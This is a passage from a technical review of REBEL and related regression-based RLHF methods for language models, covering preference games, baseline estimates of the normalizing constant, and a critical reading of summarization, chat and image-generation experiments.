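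The coverage condition is also much stronger. C_μ is the largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all policies π, since any of them could be the opponent that exploits the learned policy. One such policy always gives the response that μ is least likely to produce, so C_μ is 1 divided by the smallest probability that μ gives to any response. This is at least the number of possible responses, about 10^249 for the 53-token summaries, so the regression must be almost perfect even if μ is uniform.

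Gao and colleagues cite results on Markov games (games that unfold over several states) showing that coverage of a single policy is not enough to find an equilibrium. They conjecture that the stronger condition comes from dropping the reward function, and leave open what coverage is necessary. An intermediate step in their proof gives a more usable bound. An opponent π can beat the mixture by at most 2A√(ln|Y|/T) + √(10Cε), where C is the coverage coefficient for that opponent alone. If the regressions succeed, the mixture is therefore safe against opponents whose responses μ produces reasonably often.

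Gao and colleagues ran no experiments with cyclic preferences. All their experiments use scalar rewards.

### Making the last policy converge

Swamy and colleagues note in a footnote that an optimistic version of mirror descent makes the last policy converge. It replaces r_t with 2r_t − r_{t−1}, which estimates the next reward by extrapolating the latest change. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that after an initial phase, the last policy approaches the equilibrium at a linear rate, with the error shrinking by at least a constant factor per round. Their result requires an equilibrium that gives every response a positive probability, as in the example. When the probabilities in the example are all near one third and η = 1, an ordinary exact update increases the deviation in log-probabilities by about 6%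 per round, while the optimistic version eventually reduces it by about 7% per round.

Another approach adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues prove that the last policy then converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game, with a KL divergence that shrinks as 1/T over T rounds if the step size decreases over time. But with a penalty weight of 0.05, their bound is at least 12,800/(T + 1), so it takes about 128,000 rounds to guarantee a divergence of 0.1. The proof also assumes exact updates, and the equilibrium of the penalized game is generally not the minimax winner of the original game.

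REBEL's second penalty, weighted by γ, has the same effect if the steps are small enough. In the same example, with a uniform reference model and γ = 0.05 (the value from the summarization runs), exact updates near the equilibrium converge only if η is below about 0.82. At η = 1, the value in those runs, the policy would still spiral outward, but by only about 1% per round. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds a similar stability condition for a self-play policy gradient equivalent to online IPO, and warns that the method may be unstable when the condition fails. The paper removes the condition by embedding self-play in a proximal-point method, which solves a sequence of more strongly regularized games.

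### Does modeling cycles improve trained models?

The case for this extension depends on how common cycles are in real preference data, and the evidence is indirect. Gao and colleagues point to high annotator disagreement, but the Bradley–Terry model also predicts disagreement when responses are of similar quality. Detecting a cycle requires comparisons among at least three responses to the same prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues cite experiments in which Bradley–Terry reward models reach about 70% accuracy and pairwise preference models do clearly better. Cycles could explain part of that difference, but so could the fact that pairwise models read both responses together.

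*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the general preference model, which can learn cycles when they are present in the data. It represents each response as a vector with two coordinates per dimension of quality. In each dimension, the score of one response over another depends on the angle between their vectors. Three unit vectors 120 degrees apart form a perfect cycle, and a scale factor of 1.6 reproduces the probabilities of 0.8 in the example. On a test set of cyclic preferences, the model was almost always right, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. The general preference model needs one evaluation per response, whereas a model that takes two responses as input needs one for every pair.

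Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) found in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* that better preference modeling did not reliably produce better policies. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SPPO and with general preference optimization (GPO), which fits log-ratios to average preference scores. They ran each algorithm with a Bradley–Terry model and, separately, with a general preference model trained on the same data. The benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, has GPT-4 Turbo compare the answers with its own, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Each table cell gives the Bradley–Terry result first and the general preference model's result second.

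| Algorithm and size of preference model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | 40.01 → 36.06 | 42.12 → 45.61 | 2,136 → 2,498 |
| SPPO, 8B | 42.55 → 39.45 | 40.92 → 41.64 | 1,948 → 2,385 |
| GPO, 2B | 42.21 → 37.74 | 44.20 → 48.25 | 2,151 → 2,582 |
| GPO, 8B | 40.37 → 38.98 | 38.56 → 41.54 | 1,969 → 3,249 |

In all four comparisons, the model that can represent cycles led to longer answers and a higher raw win rate, but a lower length-controlled win rate. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. With the 8B models, both algorithms scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, but lower on WildBench's comparison with reference models.

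Umer and colleagues got a much better result with their own algorithm, general preference reinforcement learning (GPRL). Its reward is a form of the self-play reward, since it scores each response against the others sampled for the same prompt, but it computes a separate advantage for each dimension of the preference model and rescales the advantages before adding them. With an 8B preference model, GPRL reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.51%, compared with 41.92% for GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward, and its answers were shorter.

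The ablations suggest that cycles account for little of this gain. A single dimension can already represent a cycle, as the three vectors show, although Umer and colleagues treat one-dimensional GPRL as equivalent to a scalar reward. That version scored 44.21%, which is 2.3 points above GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward, or 1.0 by another figure they give for the same baseline. Most of the improvement came from going to three dimensions. Rescaling all dimensions together instead of separately lowered the score to 52.34% and lengthened the answers from 1,600 to 2,104. Cycles may still contribute, since extra dimensions can represent more complicated ones. A simpler explanation for the improvement is that separate rescaling stops any one quality, such as length, from dominating the reward.

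## Replacing the second response with an estimated baseline

REBEL compares two responses to the same prompt so that the unknown ln Z(x) cancels. Some later methods compare a whole group of responses, while others fit each response separately and estimate ln Z(x).

### From pairs to groups

Suppose we sample n responses y_1, …, y_n to a prompt x. As in the proof of the regret bound, let Δ_i be the amount by which the scaled log-ratio (1/η) ln π_θ(y_i|x)/π_t(y_i|x) exceeds the reward r(x,y_i).

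The REBEL loss on a pair is (Δ_i − Δ_j)². If Δ̄ is the mean of the n errors, the total over all pairs is

Σ_{i<j} (Δ_i − Δ_j)² = n Σ_i (Δ_i − Δ̄)²

Both sides expand to n ΣΔ_i² − (ΣΔ_i)². Adding the same constant to every error changes neither side, so ln Z(x) still drops out and the exact KL-regularized update remains the minimizer. The pairs also don't need to be formed, since for 16 responses, 16 deviations from the mean give the same total as 120 pairs.

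Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) derived this loss from the gradient in *GVPO*. They observed that many training methods multiply the gradient of each response's log-probability by a weight, and that Z(x) cancels whenever the weights for a prompt sum to zero. In group variance policy optimization (GVPO), the weight is Δ̄ − Δ_i. The corresponding loss is ½ Σ(Δ_i − Δ̄)², which is the total REBEL loss over all pairs divided by 2n. GVPO is therefore REBEL with larger groups, and with two responses its loss is a quarter of REBEL's. A successor, *GVPO++* (2026), extends the method to on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's assessment of its responses.

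Zhang, Hong and colleagues prove that the exact update is the only minimizer for any sampling distribution that can produce every response π_t can produce. This doesn't support their conclusion that training avoids poor local minima, because the theorem only identifies the policy with the lowest loss, and gradient descent on a network's weights can still get stuck elsewhere. The sampling condition can also hold without helping much in practice. If the sampler produces some worthless response once in a billion tries, the theorem applies, but a real batch is very unlikely to contain it.

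Subtracting the group mean also removes errors that all the responses share. In *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) rely on this for models that start from a fully masked response and fill in the tokens over several steps, often many at once. The exact log-probability of a response is intractable for these models, so they use random masks to estimate a lower bound on it. Any shift common to the group's estimates cancels along with ln Z(x). As in REBEL, the update reverses if a response overshoots its target.

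All of this requires at least two responses per prompt. With only one, the group mean is that response's own value, so its deviation from the mean is always zero and the model learns nothing from it.

### Two estimates of ln Z(x)

A loss that treats each response separately needs a baseline b(x) in place of the missing comparison:

( (1/η) ln π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x) − [ r(x,y) − b(x) ] )²

The exact baseline is (1/η) ln Z(x). SPPO replaces it with a constant, but most methods estimate it from the rewards of n sampled responses. There are two common formulas:

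- the log-mean-exponential, b = (1/η) ln [ (1/n) Σ_j exp(η r(x,y_j)) ]
- the mean reward, b = (1/n) Σ_j r(x,y_j)

Brantley and colleagues use the log-mean-exponential in A*-PO, which regresses toward a fixed optimal policy. Before training, they sample eight responses to each prompt from the starting model and compute the baseline once. Each training round then needs only one new response per prompt, sampled from the current policy. The log-ratio is still relative to the starting model.

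*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) adapts this loss to large training systems, where separate software generates the responses, often with an older copy of the model. Its algorithm, OAPL, samples responses from that older copy and also uses it as the reference policy in the log-ratios. At fixed intervals, OAPL updates the copy and discards the stored responses, so that each baseline is estimated from a single policy's responses.

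The mean reward is the simpler choice. According to Xu and colleagues, Moonshot AI used it to train its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models. The two formulas agree when η is close to zero, and as η grows, the log-mean-exponential approaches the highest reward in the group. If one of eight responses is correct, the mean reward is 0.125, while the log-mean-exponential is 0.195 for η = 1 and 0.998 for η = 1,000.

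Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives the exact difference between the mean reward and the true baseline. Averaging the closed form of the update over responses from π_t yields

(1/η) ln Z(x) = E_{y∼π_t}[r(x,y)] + (1/η) KL(π_t‖π_{t+1})

The mean reward leaves out the KL term. In the three-response example, ln Z(x) is 0.620, the mean reward is 0.5 and the KL divergence is 0.120. The KL term is small for small updates and grows as the updates get larger.

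To see what a wrong baseline does, we can split the total single-response loss for a group:

Σ_i (Δ_i + b)² = Σ_i (Δ_i − Δ̄)² + n (Δ̄ + b)²

The first part is the group version of REBEL's loss. The second part fixes the average log-ratio, which REBEL leaves unconstrained. When b is the group's mean reward, the second part is n/η² times the square of the average log-ratio, so it is smallest when that average is zero. But over many responses from π_t, the average log-ratio is −KL(π_t‖π_θ), which is negative for every policy except π_t. The mean-reward loss therefore also penalizes any change to the policy.

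### What the mean-reward loss optimizes

Xu and colleagues derived the policy that minimizes the mean-reward loss with unlimited samples. Let A(y) be the reward minus its average under π_t, and let u(y) be the log-ratio. Without constraints, the loss would be lowest at u = ηA. But the new probabilities must add up to one, so the average of e^u under π_t must be 1. The average of e^{ηA} exceeds 1 unless all rewards are equal. For example, if 10% of responses are correct, rewards are 1 and 0, and η is 2, the targets are 1.8 for correct responses and −0.2 for wrong ones. Probabilities that matched these targets would add up to 0.1e^{1.8} + 0.9e^{−0.2}, or about 1.34.

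We therefore minimize ½E[(u − ηA)²] subject to E[e^u] = 1. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

u(y) + λe^{u(y)} = ηA(y)

Now let w = λe^u. The equation implies that we^w = λ exp(ηA). The Lambert W function, named after an eighteenth-century mathematician, is the inverse of we^w, so w = W(λ exp(ηA)). The solution is

π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) exp( ηA(y) − W(λ exp(ηA(y))) )

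where λ takes the value that makes the probabilities add up to one.

The exact update would lower every target by the same amount, ln 1.34 ≈ 0.29. The mean-reward solution lowers each target by λe^u, which is proportional to the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one. In the example, λ is about 0.16, so the log-ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.24 for correct responses but only from −0.2 to −0.32 for wrong ones. Success rises to about 35%, compared with 45% under the exact update. Least squares lowers the log-ratio more for correct responses because the same reduction frees more probability when the ratio is high.

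Xu and colleagues also show that the same policy maximizes

E_π[r] − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t) − (λ/2η) χ²(π‖π_t)

The last term is the χ² divergence, the average over π_t of (π(y|x)/π_t(y|x) − 1)². Setting the derivative with respect to the ratio e^u to zero gives r − u/η − λe^u/η = constant, which is the earlier equation divided by η. The χ² term grows with the square of the ratio, so it penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily than the KL term does.

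For binary rewards, all correct responses share one ratio and all wrong responses share another. The mean-reward solution is then identical to an exact update with a smaller step size, which the last column of the table shows.

| Success before | η | Exact update | Mean-reward loss | Equivalent η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 6.9% | 6.0% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 2 | 45% | 35% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 88% | 83% | 1.6 |
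| 1% | 10 | 99.6% | 26% | 3.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 99.96% | 75% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 10 | 99.995% | 99.7% | 5.7 |

The difference is largest when η is high and correct responses are rare. If the success rate rises from p to q, the χ² divergence is (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)). For large η, its weight λ/2η approaches p(1 − p)/2, so the penalty approaches (q − p)²/2 even as the KL penalty vanishes. Near q = 1, increasing q then raises the objective at a rate of only about p instead of 1. The share of wrong answers therefore shrinks roughly as exp(−pη), compared with exp(−η) under the exact update.

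This caution is useful because rare successes are also the hardest to measure. In the earlier example of eight samples with η = 10 and one correct response in a hundred, the eight usually include no correct response. When both estimates are multiplied by η, the log-mean-exponential is then off by 5.4 and the mean reward by 0.1. If exactly one of the eight is correct, the errors are 2.5 and 1.15. Xu and colleagues' analysis suggests that the log-mean-exponential becomes reliable only when the number of samples exceeds about 1/p. In their training runs, it was much less stable than the mean.

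Unlike the theorem, their code divides each squared error by the length of the response. With this weight, the derivation gives a correction that is also proportional to length. A long correct answer then gains less probability than a short one with the same reward, which would not happen under either the exact update or the χ² formula.

### How the baseline changes the target

*Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* (Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues, 2026) extends the Lambert-W analysis to other baselines. A baseline that depends only on the prompt changes the policy that minimizes a regression loss, but it does not affect the average policy gradient or the average first step on that loss.

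A is now the reward minus the baseline used in the loss. If every response met its target, the total probability would be the average of exp(ηA) under π_t. If this total exceeds one, λ is positive and the fit has to remove probability, mostly from the responses with the highest ratios. If it is below one, λ is negative and the fit has to add probability, mostly to those same responses. Only the exact baseline gives a total of one and λ = 0. The table applies this to the example with 10% success and η = 2.

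| Baseline | Value | Total if all targets are met | Success after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward minus 1/η | −0.4 | 3.65 | 20% |
| None | 0 | 1.64 | 29% |
| Mean reward | 0.1 | 1.34 | 35% |
| Exact | 0.247 | 1 | 45% |
| Too high | 0.4 | 0.74 | 58% |

A negative λ also makes the log-ratio sensitive to errors in ηA. The effect of a small error is multiplied by 1/(1 + λe^u), which grows without limit as λe^u approaches −1.

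Sakhi and colleagues argue that OAPL's derivation leads to a negative λ. The derivation uses the same η for the baseline and the regression, and it computes each response's baseline from a group that includes that response. So within each group, exp(ηA) averages exactly one, where A is the advantage. But the target for a response depends on its average advantage over all the groups in which it could appear. By Jensen's inequality, when A is replaced by this average, the mean of exp(ηA) is at most one, and less than one when rewards vary.

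They describe the resulting target as more aggressive than the KL-regularized update, but that is true only relative to the averaged advantages. Those are too small because a correct response raises its own baseline, which shrinks the gap between correct and wrong responses. With a 10% success rate, η = 2 and groups of eight, λ is slightly negative, yet the target success rate is 36%, below the exact update's 45%.

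The problem is worse at the step sizes people use. At η = 1,000, with the same success rate and group size, the total probability if all targets are met is only 0.52. The missing probability would go to correct responses with unlimited data, but in a real batch it may go to responses that were never sampled. For example, if one response in a group of eight is correct, the log-mean-exponential gives it an advantage of 0.002 and each wrong response an advantage of −0.998, so training consists almost entirely of making sampled responses less likely. With the mean reward as the baseline, the advantages are 0.875 and −0.125, which sum to zero over the group.

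A*-PO and OAPL both depart from their derivations by using two step sizes. The baseline uses η = 2 in A*-PO and η = 1 in OAPL, while the regression uses η = 1,000 in both. Brantley and colleagues explain that a small η makes the baseline smoother, and a large η in the regression leaves the policy freer to optimize the reward. Another reason for a small η in the baseline, according to Sakhi and colleagues, is that it moves the baseline toward the mean reward and makes λ positive. OAPL as implemented is therefore close to the Kimi loss, although Ritter and colleagues distinguish their method from REBEL and Kimi K2 by its estimate of ln Z(x). Brantley and colleagues got better results as they moved the baseline away from the mean, up to a point, so the mean is not necessarily the best choice.

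The argument about negative λ fits A*-PO less well, though Sakhi and colleagues apply it there too. A*-PO computes its baseline from separate samples, so a training response cannot raise its own baseline. The log-mean-exponential underestimates the exact baseline on average, which makes the target more cautious, although the baseline for an individual prompt can still be too high.

With two step sizes, the targets are also far out of reach. When one response in eight is correct, OAPL's target log-ratios are about 805 for the correct response and −195 for the others. A limited number of gradient steps will cover only a small part of that distance, so the quadratic term has little influence and the method behaves much like REINFORCE with a baseline. The policy that minimizes the loss is therefore a poor predictor of the policy that training produces.

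Sakhi and colleagues propose a single step size and the advantage A = r − r̄ + 1/η, where r̄ is the group's mean reward. These choices guarantee that λ is at least 1. Since ηA averages 1 over the group, and W(e^z) is convex and equals 1 at z = 1, the average of W(exp(ηA)) is at least 1. The new probabilities would therefore sum to at least 1 if λ were 1. Increasing λ lowers the sum, so the correct λ cannot be below 1.

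Their runs with this baseline were more stable than runs with OAPL's original baseline, but they did not compare it with the plain mean reward or with OAPL's two step sizes, so the comparison doesn't show that the shift itself helps. At η = 1,000 the shift is only 0.001, and with 10% success the plain mean already gives a λ of about 90. When every response in a group is wrong, the shift makes the target log-ratio 1 for all of them, so training initially makes each sampled wrong answer more likely. These updates cancel on average across samples, but they add noise.

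### The cost of pairing

Pairing keeps the exact update as its target, but every gradient step needs the current log-probabilities of at least two responses to the same prompt. A baseline depends only on rewards, so training can compute it once and then process each response separately, which takes less memory.

A baseline doesn't always reduce the number of responses to generate. For each prompt, A*-PO samples eight responses in advance and one in each pass over the data, while REBEL samples two in each pass when both come from the current policy. A*-PO therefore generates fewer responses only after more than eight passes, although the eight responses sampled in advance require no gradient computation. OAPL and the mean-reward method sample a whole group for each prompt, so they could use the exact group loss on the same data.

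Zhang avoids groups by applying the KL-regularized update to each next token instead of to the whole response. A token's advantage averages zero under the policy that generated it, so the intercept that best fits the current policy is 1/η times the KL divergence between two next-token distributions. Training then needs only one response per prompt. But updating per token changes the objective, because these updates generally do not combine into the exact update for whole responses.

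An approximate baseline can still be better than exact pairing when a batch covers few responses. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the REBEL loss on a batch containing only A and B was zero both for a sensible policy and for one that moved 90% of the probability to the worthless C. With the mean reward of A and B as the baseline, the total loss is 0.10 for the sensible policy and 10.7 for the other, because the other makes both sampled responses much less likely. The term that rules out this failure is the same one that moves the target away from the exact update.

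## Experiments on summarization, chat and image generation

In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested REBEL on three tasks: summarizing forum posts, answering chat prompts and generating images. They conclude that it performs at least as well as PPO and DPO and needs less computation than PPO. The summarization tables show the quality of the finished models, and separate measurements show time and memory use. They plot reward against the number of reward queries only for image generation.

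### Summarization of Reddit posts

The TL;DR dataset contains Reddit posts with human-written summaries. Gao and colleagues used open Pythia models from 2023 with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model had already been trained on the human summaries and was paired with a reward model of the same size. REBEL and the other online methods trained on 117,000 posts, while DPO trained on a separate set of about 93,000 human comparisons. Training updated all the weights of the largest model, but for the two smaller ones it updated only low-rank adapters, which are extra matrices added to a frozen network.

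For each of 600 test posts, GPT-4 read the post with two summaries, one from the model and one from a human, then wrote a one-sentence comparison and named the better summary. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won, averaged over three training seeds. Gao and colleagues copied the figures marked with an asterisk from other papers.

| Algorithm | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
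| Starting model | 24.9 | 28.2 | 45.2 |
| DPO | 42.7 | 53.7 | 68.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 63.1 | – |
| REINFORCE | – | – | 70.7* |
| RLOO, two samples | – | – | 74.2* |
| RLOO, four samples | – | – | 77.9* |
| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 | 77.6* |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 | 78.1 |

REBEL has the highest win rate at every model size, but its lead over PPO is small. The leads at 1.4B and 2.8B are 3.4 and 2.8 points, and the standard deviation of win rates across seeds is 1.3 to 1.4 points. With three seeds per method, a t-test gives p-values of about 0.04 and 0.06, on either side of the usual 0.05 significance threshold.

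At 6.9B parameters, REBEL is 0.5 points ahead of PPO and 0.2 ahead of four-sample RLOO. These leads are negligible, since REBEL's own standard deviation at that size is 1.74 points. The REINFORCE and RLOO figures come from Ahmadian and colleagues, and the PPO figure from a 2024 study of PPO implementations by Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, so differences in training or judging could also easily explain the gaps. Using that PPO figure was fair to PPO, because Ahmadian and colleagues' own PPO run scored ten points lower.

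The comparison with iterative DPO is better controlled because the two methods differ mainly in the loss. REBEL won by 7.9 points at 1.4B and 7.1 at 2.8B, which suggests that the size of the reward gap is useful information. But the penalty weights also differed. Iterative DPO used 0.05, equivalent to η = 20, while REBEL used η = 1. At 2.8B, η = 1 was the best of four values tested, and with any of the other three, REBEL would have scored below both PPO and iterative DPO.

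Beating the human summary is also a modest achievement. In one published example, a man writes that he has been with his girlfriend for five years and has developed feelings for a friend. The human summary mentions the long relationship. REBEL's summary repeats phrases from the post but leaves out the girlfriend, so it is unclear who "we" refers to in "we decided to give us a week alone". GPT-4 still preferred REBEL's summary, judging the human one too brief and disjointed.

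### Reward and distance from the starting model

A policy can usually get a higher reward by moving further from the starting model, so Gao and colleagues also report the reward model's score and the KL divergence.

| Algorithm | Reward, 1.4B | KL, 1.4B | Reward, 2.8B | KL, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.10 | 29.6 | 2.40 | 64.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 1.73 | 29.7 | 2.37 | 28.1 |
| PPO | 1.74 | 29.3 | 2.37 | 27.2 |
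| REBEL | 1.84 | 32.6 | 2.44 | 29.0 |

REBEL earned more reward than PPO at both model sizes but also moved further from the starting model. Both algorithms were trained with a KL penalty of weight 0.05, so we can compare them on their shared objective, the reward minus 0.05 times the divergence from the starting model. At 2.8B, this is 1.01 for PPO and 0.99 for REBEL. At 1.4B, it is 0.28 for PPO and 0.21 for REBEL. These gaps are no larger than one would expect from the variation between seeds. (The calculation ignores the fixed reward for summaries that exceed the length limit.) By this measure, REBEL did not optimize the objective better than PPO. It reached a slightly different balance between reward and divergence, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries.

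The same pattern appears between a single pair of 2.8B models, one trained with REBEL and one with PPO. Gao and colleagues sorted the models' summaries into ten groups by their divergence from the starting model. REBEL's summaries had higher rewards than PPO's where the divergence was small, but its best-scoring summaries diverged more.

The reward score also predicts GPT-4's judgment imperfectly. At 2.8B, DPO's score of 2.40 is slightly above PPO's, but its win rate is 13.7 points lower and its divergence is more than twice as large. Iterative DPO and PPO have the same reward and nearly the same divergence, but their win rates differ by 4.3 points. This gap is larger than REBEL's win-rate lead over PPO, so REBEL's lead need not come from better optimization of the reward.

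*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) presents a later variant of REBEL that treats each observed reward difference as a noisy measurement of the true one. The variant minimizes the highest average REBEL loss over all data distributions within a set distance of the sampled one, rather than the average loss on the sampled pairs. The paper defines versions that measure this distance with the KL divergence, the χ² divergence and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

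Gao and colleagues also plot the regression error during the 6.9B run, as evidence for the regret bound's assumption that each regression succeeds. They call the error relatively low, given that most rewards were between −10 and 10. This standard is lenient because two summaries of the same post by the same policy tend to have much closer rewards than two arbitrary summaries, so even a policy that learned nothing could have a low error relative to the full range. The plot also doesn't show the error for pairs outside the training batches.

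### Time and memory

Gao and colleagues measured each method's peak memory use and the time it took to process a batch of 512 prompts, including generation and weight updates. They ran the 2.8B models on A6000 graphics cards and averaged the measurements over 100 batches. Their bar charts have axes that run to 120 seconds and 40 gigabytes.

PPO and four-sample RLOO were slower than REBEL and used more memory, PPO because of its value network and RLOO because it generates twice as many responses. Two-sample RLOO and iterative DPO took about as much time and memory as REBEL, since they also generate two responses per prompt. REINFORCE and DPO were faster and used less memory.

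These measurements support the claim that REBEL needs less computation than PPO, at least for this model and implementation. The 2.8B runs trained only adapters, so the saving would probably be different with full training, where PPO needs gradients and optimizer state for every weight of two large networks.

The charts list the methods in order of win rate to show that REBEL uses the fewest computing resources of the three best. But there are no published win rates for RLOO at 2.8B. The claim that four-sample RLOO matches REBEL's quality relies on the copied win rate for the 6.9B model, while the resource measurements are for the 2.8B model.

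### Reward queries on text

The comparison with RLOO is the best evidence on text that REBEL learns from fewer samples. For a batch of 512 prompts, REBEL generates and scores 1,024 summaries. Four-sample RLOO uses 2,048 and had almost the same win rate at 6.9B, while two-sample RLOO uses 1,024 and had a win rate 3.9 points lower than REBEL's. One plausible reason is that REBEL made four passes over each batch, so it got more updates out of the same summaries.

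However, this comparison counts samples per batch, and the RLOO runs were done elsewhere. By the same arithmetic, PPO would also look better than REBEL, because it normally generates only one response per prompt and its copied win rate is just 0.5 points lower. A fair test would plot each method's quality against its total number of reward queries.

In an appendix to the REBEL paper, Gao and colleagues tracked the reward and divergence of the 2.8B models throughout training, with the same number of samples per update for REBEL and PPO. REBEL moved further from the starting model and reached higher rewards, but toward the end the two methods had similar rewards and divergences. The plot shows reward against divergence rather than samples, so it doesn't show how many queries REBEL saved during training.

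The total number of samples is uncertain. The listed settings specify a single pass over the posts, or about 229 batches, but the appendix shows training over 2,000 steps and 8,000 gradient updates. That is almost nine passes if each step uses a batch of 512 posts, though the run may have been a single pass if the batches were smaller.

### Reward queries on images

The image experiment measures reward per query. Gao and colleagues started from a latent consistency model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in only a few steps. The prompts were the names of 45 common animals. The reward was the LAION aesthetic score, a learned prediction of how people would rate an image from 1 to 10. The baseline, which they call PPO, was a policy gradient method with PPO's clipping but no value network.

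REBEL and PPO used the same number of reward queries and gradient updates. Over three seeds, REBEL's score rose faster at first, and PPO later caught up. Gao and colleagues' learning curves extend to about 60,000 queries. The paper also shows five images from each method at an intermediate checkpoint, with scores of 7.1 to 7.4 for REBEL and 6.0 to 7.1 for PPO.

This is direct evidence that REBEL can reach a given reward with fewer queries, but only for part of the training run. It has an advantage when the goal is a moderate score with few queries, but not when there are enough queries to reach the plateau.

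It is also unclear how much of REBEL's early lead comes from the regression loss. Gao and colleagues describe the loss as the main difference between the two implementations, but they also tuned the learning rate and batch size. The final learning rate was 0.0003 for REBEL and 0.0001 for PPO, the lowest of the four values they tried. PPO's clipping range was also 0.0001, so an action stopped contributing once its probability had changed by 0.01% in the direction of the update. PPO made two passes over each set of samples and REBEL made one. Larger steps could explain much of REBEL's early lead. If the regression loss makes larger steps safe, that is an advantage, but the experiment does not test whether it does.

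The tests used the same score that training maximized, so they do not show whether the images were better in other respects. Both methods turned plain pictures of animals into artistic drawings, which the aesthetic predictor tends to rate most highly. Gao and colleagues note that REBEL's images had lusher backgrounds. The experiment used only 45 prompts, so it also provides no evidence about larger tasks. In Deng and colleagues' tests, PRDP had a large lead over a PPO-based method only with far more prompts, so the animal prompts may have been too easy to reveal a difference between REBEL and PPO.

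### OpenChat and the comparison with APA

For chat, Gao and colleagues compared REBEL with advantage-induced policy alignment (APA), which also uses a squared loss but fits it to estimated advantages instead of relative rewards. APA had been used to train a public model, Starling-LM-7B-alpha, from the 7-billion-parameter OpenChat-3.5. Gao and colleagues trained OpenChat-3.5 with REBEL, using Starling's reward model and its dataset of 183,000 prompts. They updated only the last four layers, with η = 1 and batches of 32 prompts. The run took four days on eight H100 GPUs.

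| Measure | OpenChat-3.5 | APA | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.69 | 7.43 | 8.06 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | 12.2 | 14.7 | 17.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw (%) | 11.7 | 14.2 | 12.8 |
| Average of six academic benchmarks (%) | 68.3 | 68.3 | 68.4 |

REBEL scores higher than APA on MT-Bench and in length-controlled win rate, but APA's raw win rate is 1.4 points higher. Gao and colleagues' statement that REBEL outperforms APA on both chat benchmarks therefore holds only if the win rate is corrected for length. The correction adds 4.5 points to REBEL's win rate and 0.5 to APA's, which suggests that REBEL's answers were shorter. The raw difference is small, given that *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* reports a standard error of 1.1 points for raw win rates of about 11% on the same benchmark.

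On MT-Bench, which has 80 questions in eight categories, REBEL beat both other models in six categories: writing, roleplay, mathematics, extraction, science and humanities. Scores on the six academic benchmarks, which include general knowledge and school mathematics, barely changed. REBEL therefore improved the style or helpfulness of the answers without measurably harming the model's other abilities.

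The comparison uses one finished model per method, so it cannot separate the effect of the loss from other differences in training. Gao and colleagues evaluated the public Starling model instead of running APA themselves. They also report no learning curves or resource use for APA, so the experiment does not show whether REBEL needed fewer samples.

### An independent comparison on chat

Independent tests of REBEL on these tasks are scarce. The most extensive is in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, which uses REBEL as a baseline for a new method, QRPO, and reports less favorable results.

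QRPO replaces each reward with its quantile, the fraction of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If the reward is continuous, the quantiles of the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z(x) is exactly (e^η − 1)/η for every prompt. QRPO can therefore fit each response on its own without estimating Z(x), but it still has to estimate the quantiles from samples.

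The experiments compare QRPO with REBEL, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that divides log-probabilities by response length and has no reference model. They use two starting models, Llama 8B Tülu 3 SFT and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, and two datasets. One reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the scores for REBEL and QRPO and the win–loss labels for DPO and SimPO. For each combination of model and dataset, every algorithm was tried with nine settings of the learning rate and penalty weight on each of six kinds of training data. A validation set determined which model to test. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

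| Starting model and dataset | REBEL | DPO | SimPO | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 46.3 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 50.6 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 39.5 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 49.8 |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 40.7 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 31.5 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 38.8 |

All four methods greatly improved on the starting models, which scored 18% and 27% to 28%. But REBEL came last in three of the four cases and was only 0.1 points ahead of DPO in the other. Its average reward, measured by ArmoRM on held-out prompts before any correction for length, was also slightly lower than DPO's in all four cases, even though REBEL trained on the numerical scores and DPO trained only on which response won.

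On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the proportion of tests a program passes, REBEL raised the average pass rate from 20.9% to 26.1%. DPO reached 30.2% and QRPO 32.7%. A numerical pass rate should suit REBEL better than DPO, so this result is further evidence against a general advantage for relative rewards.

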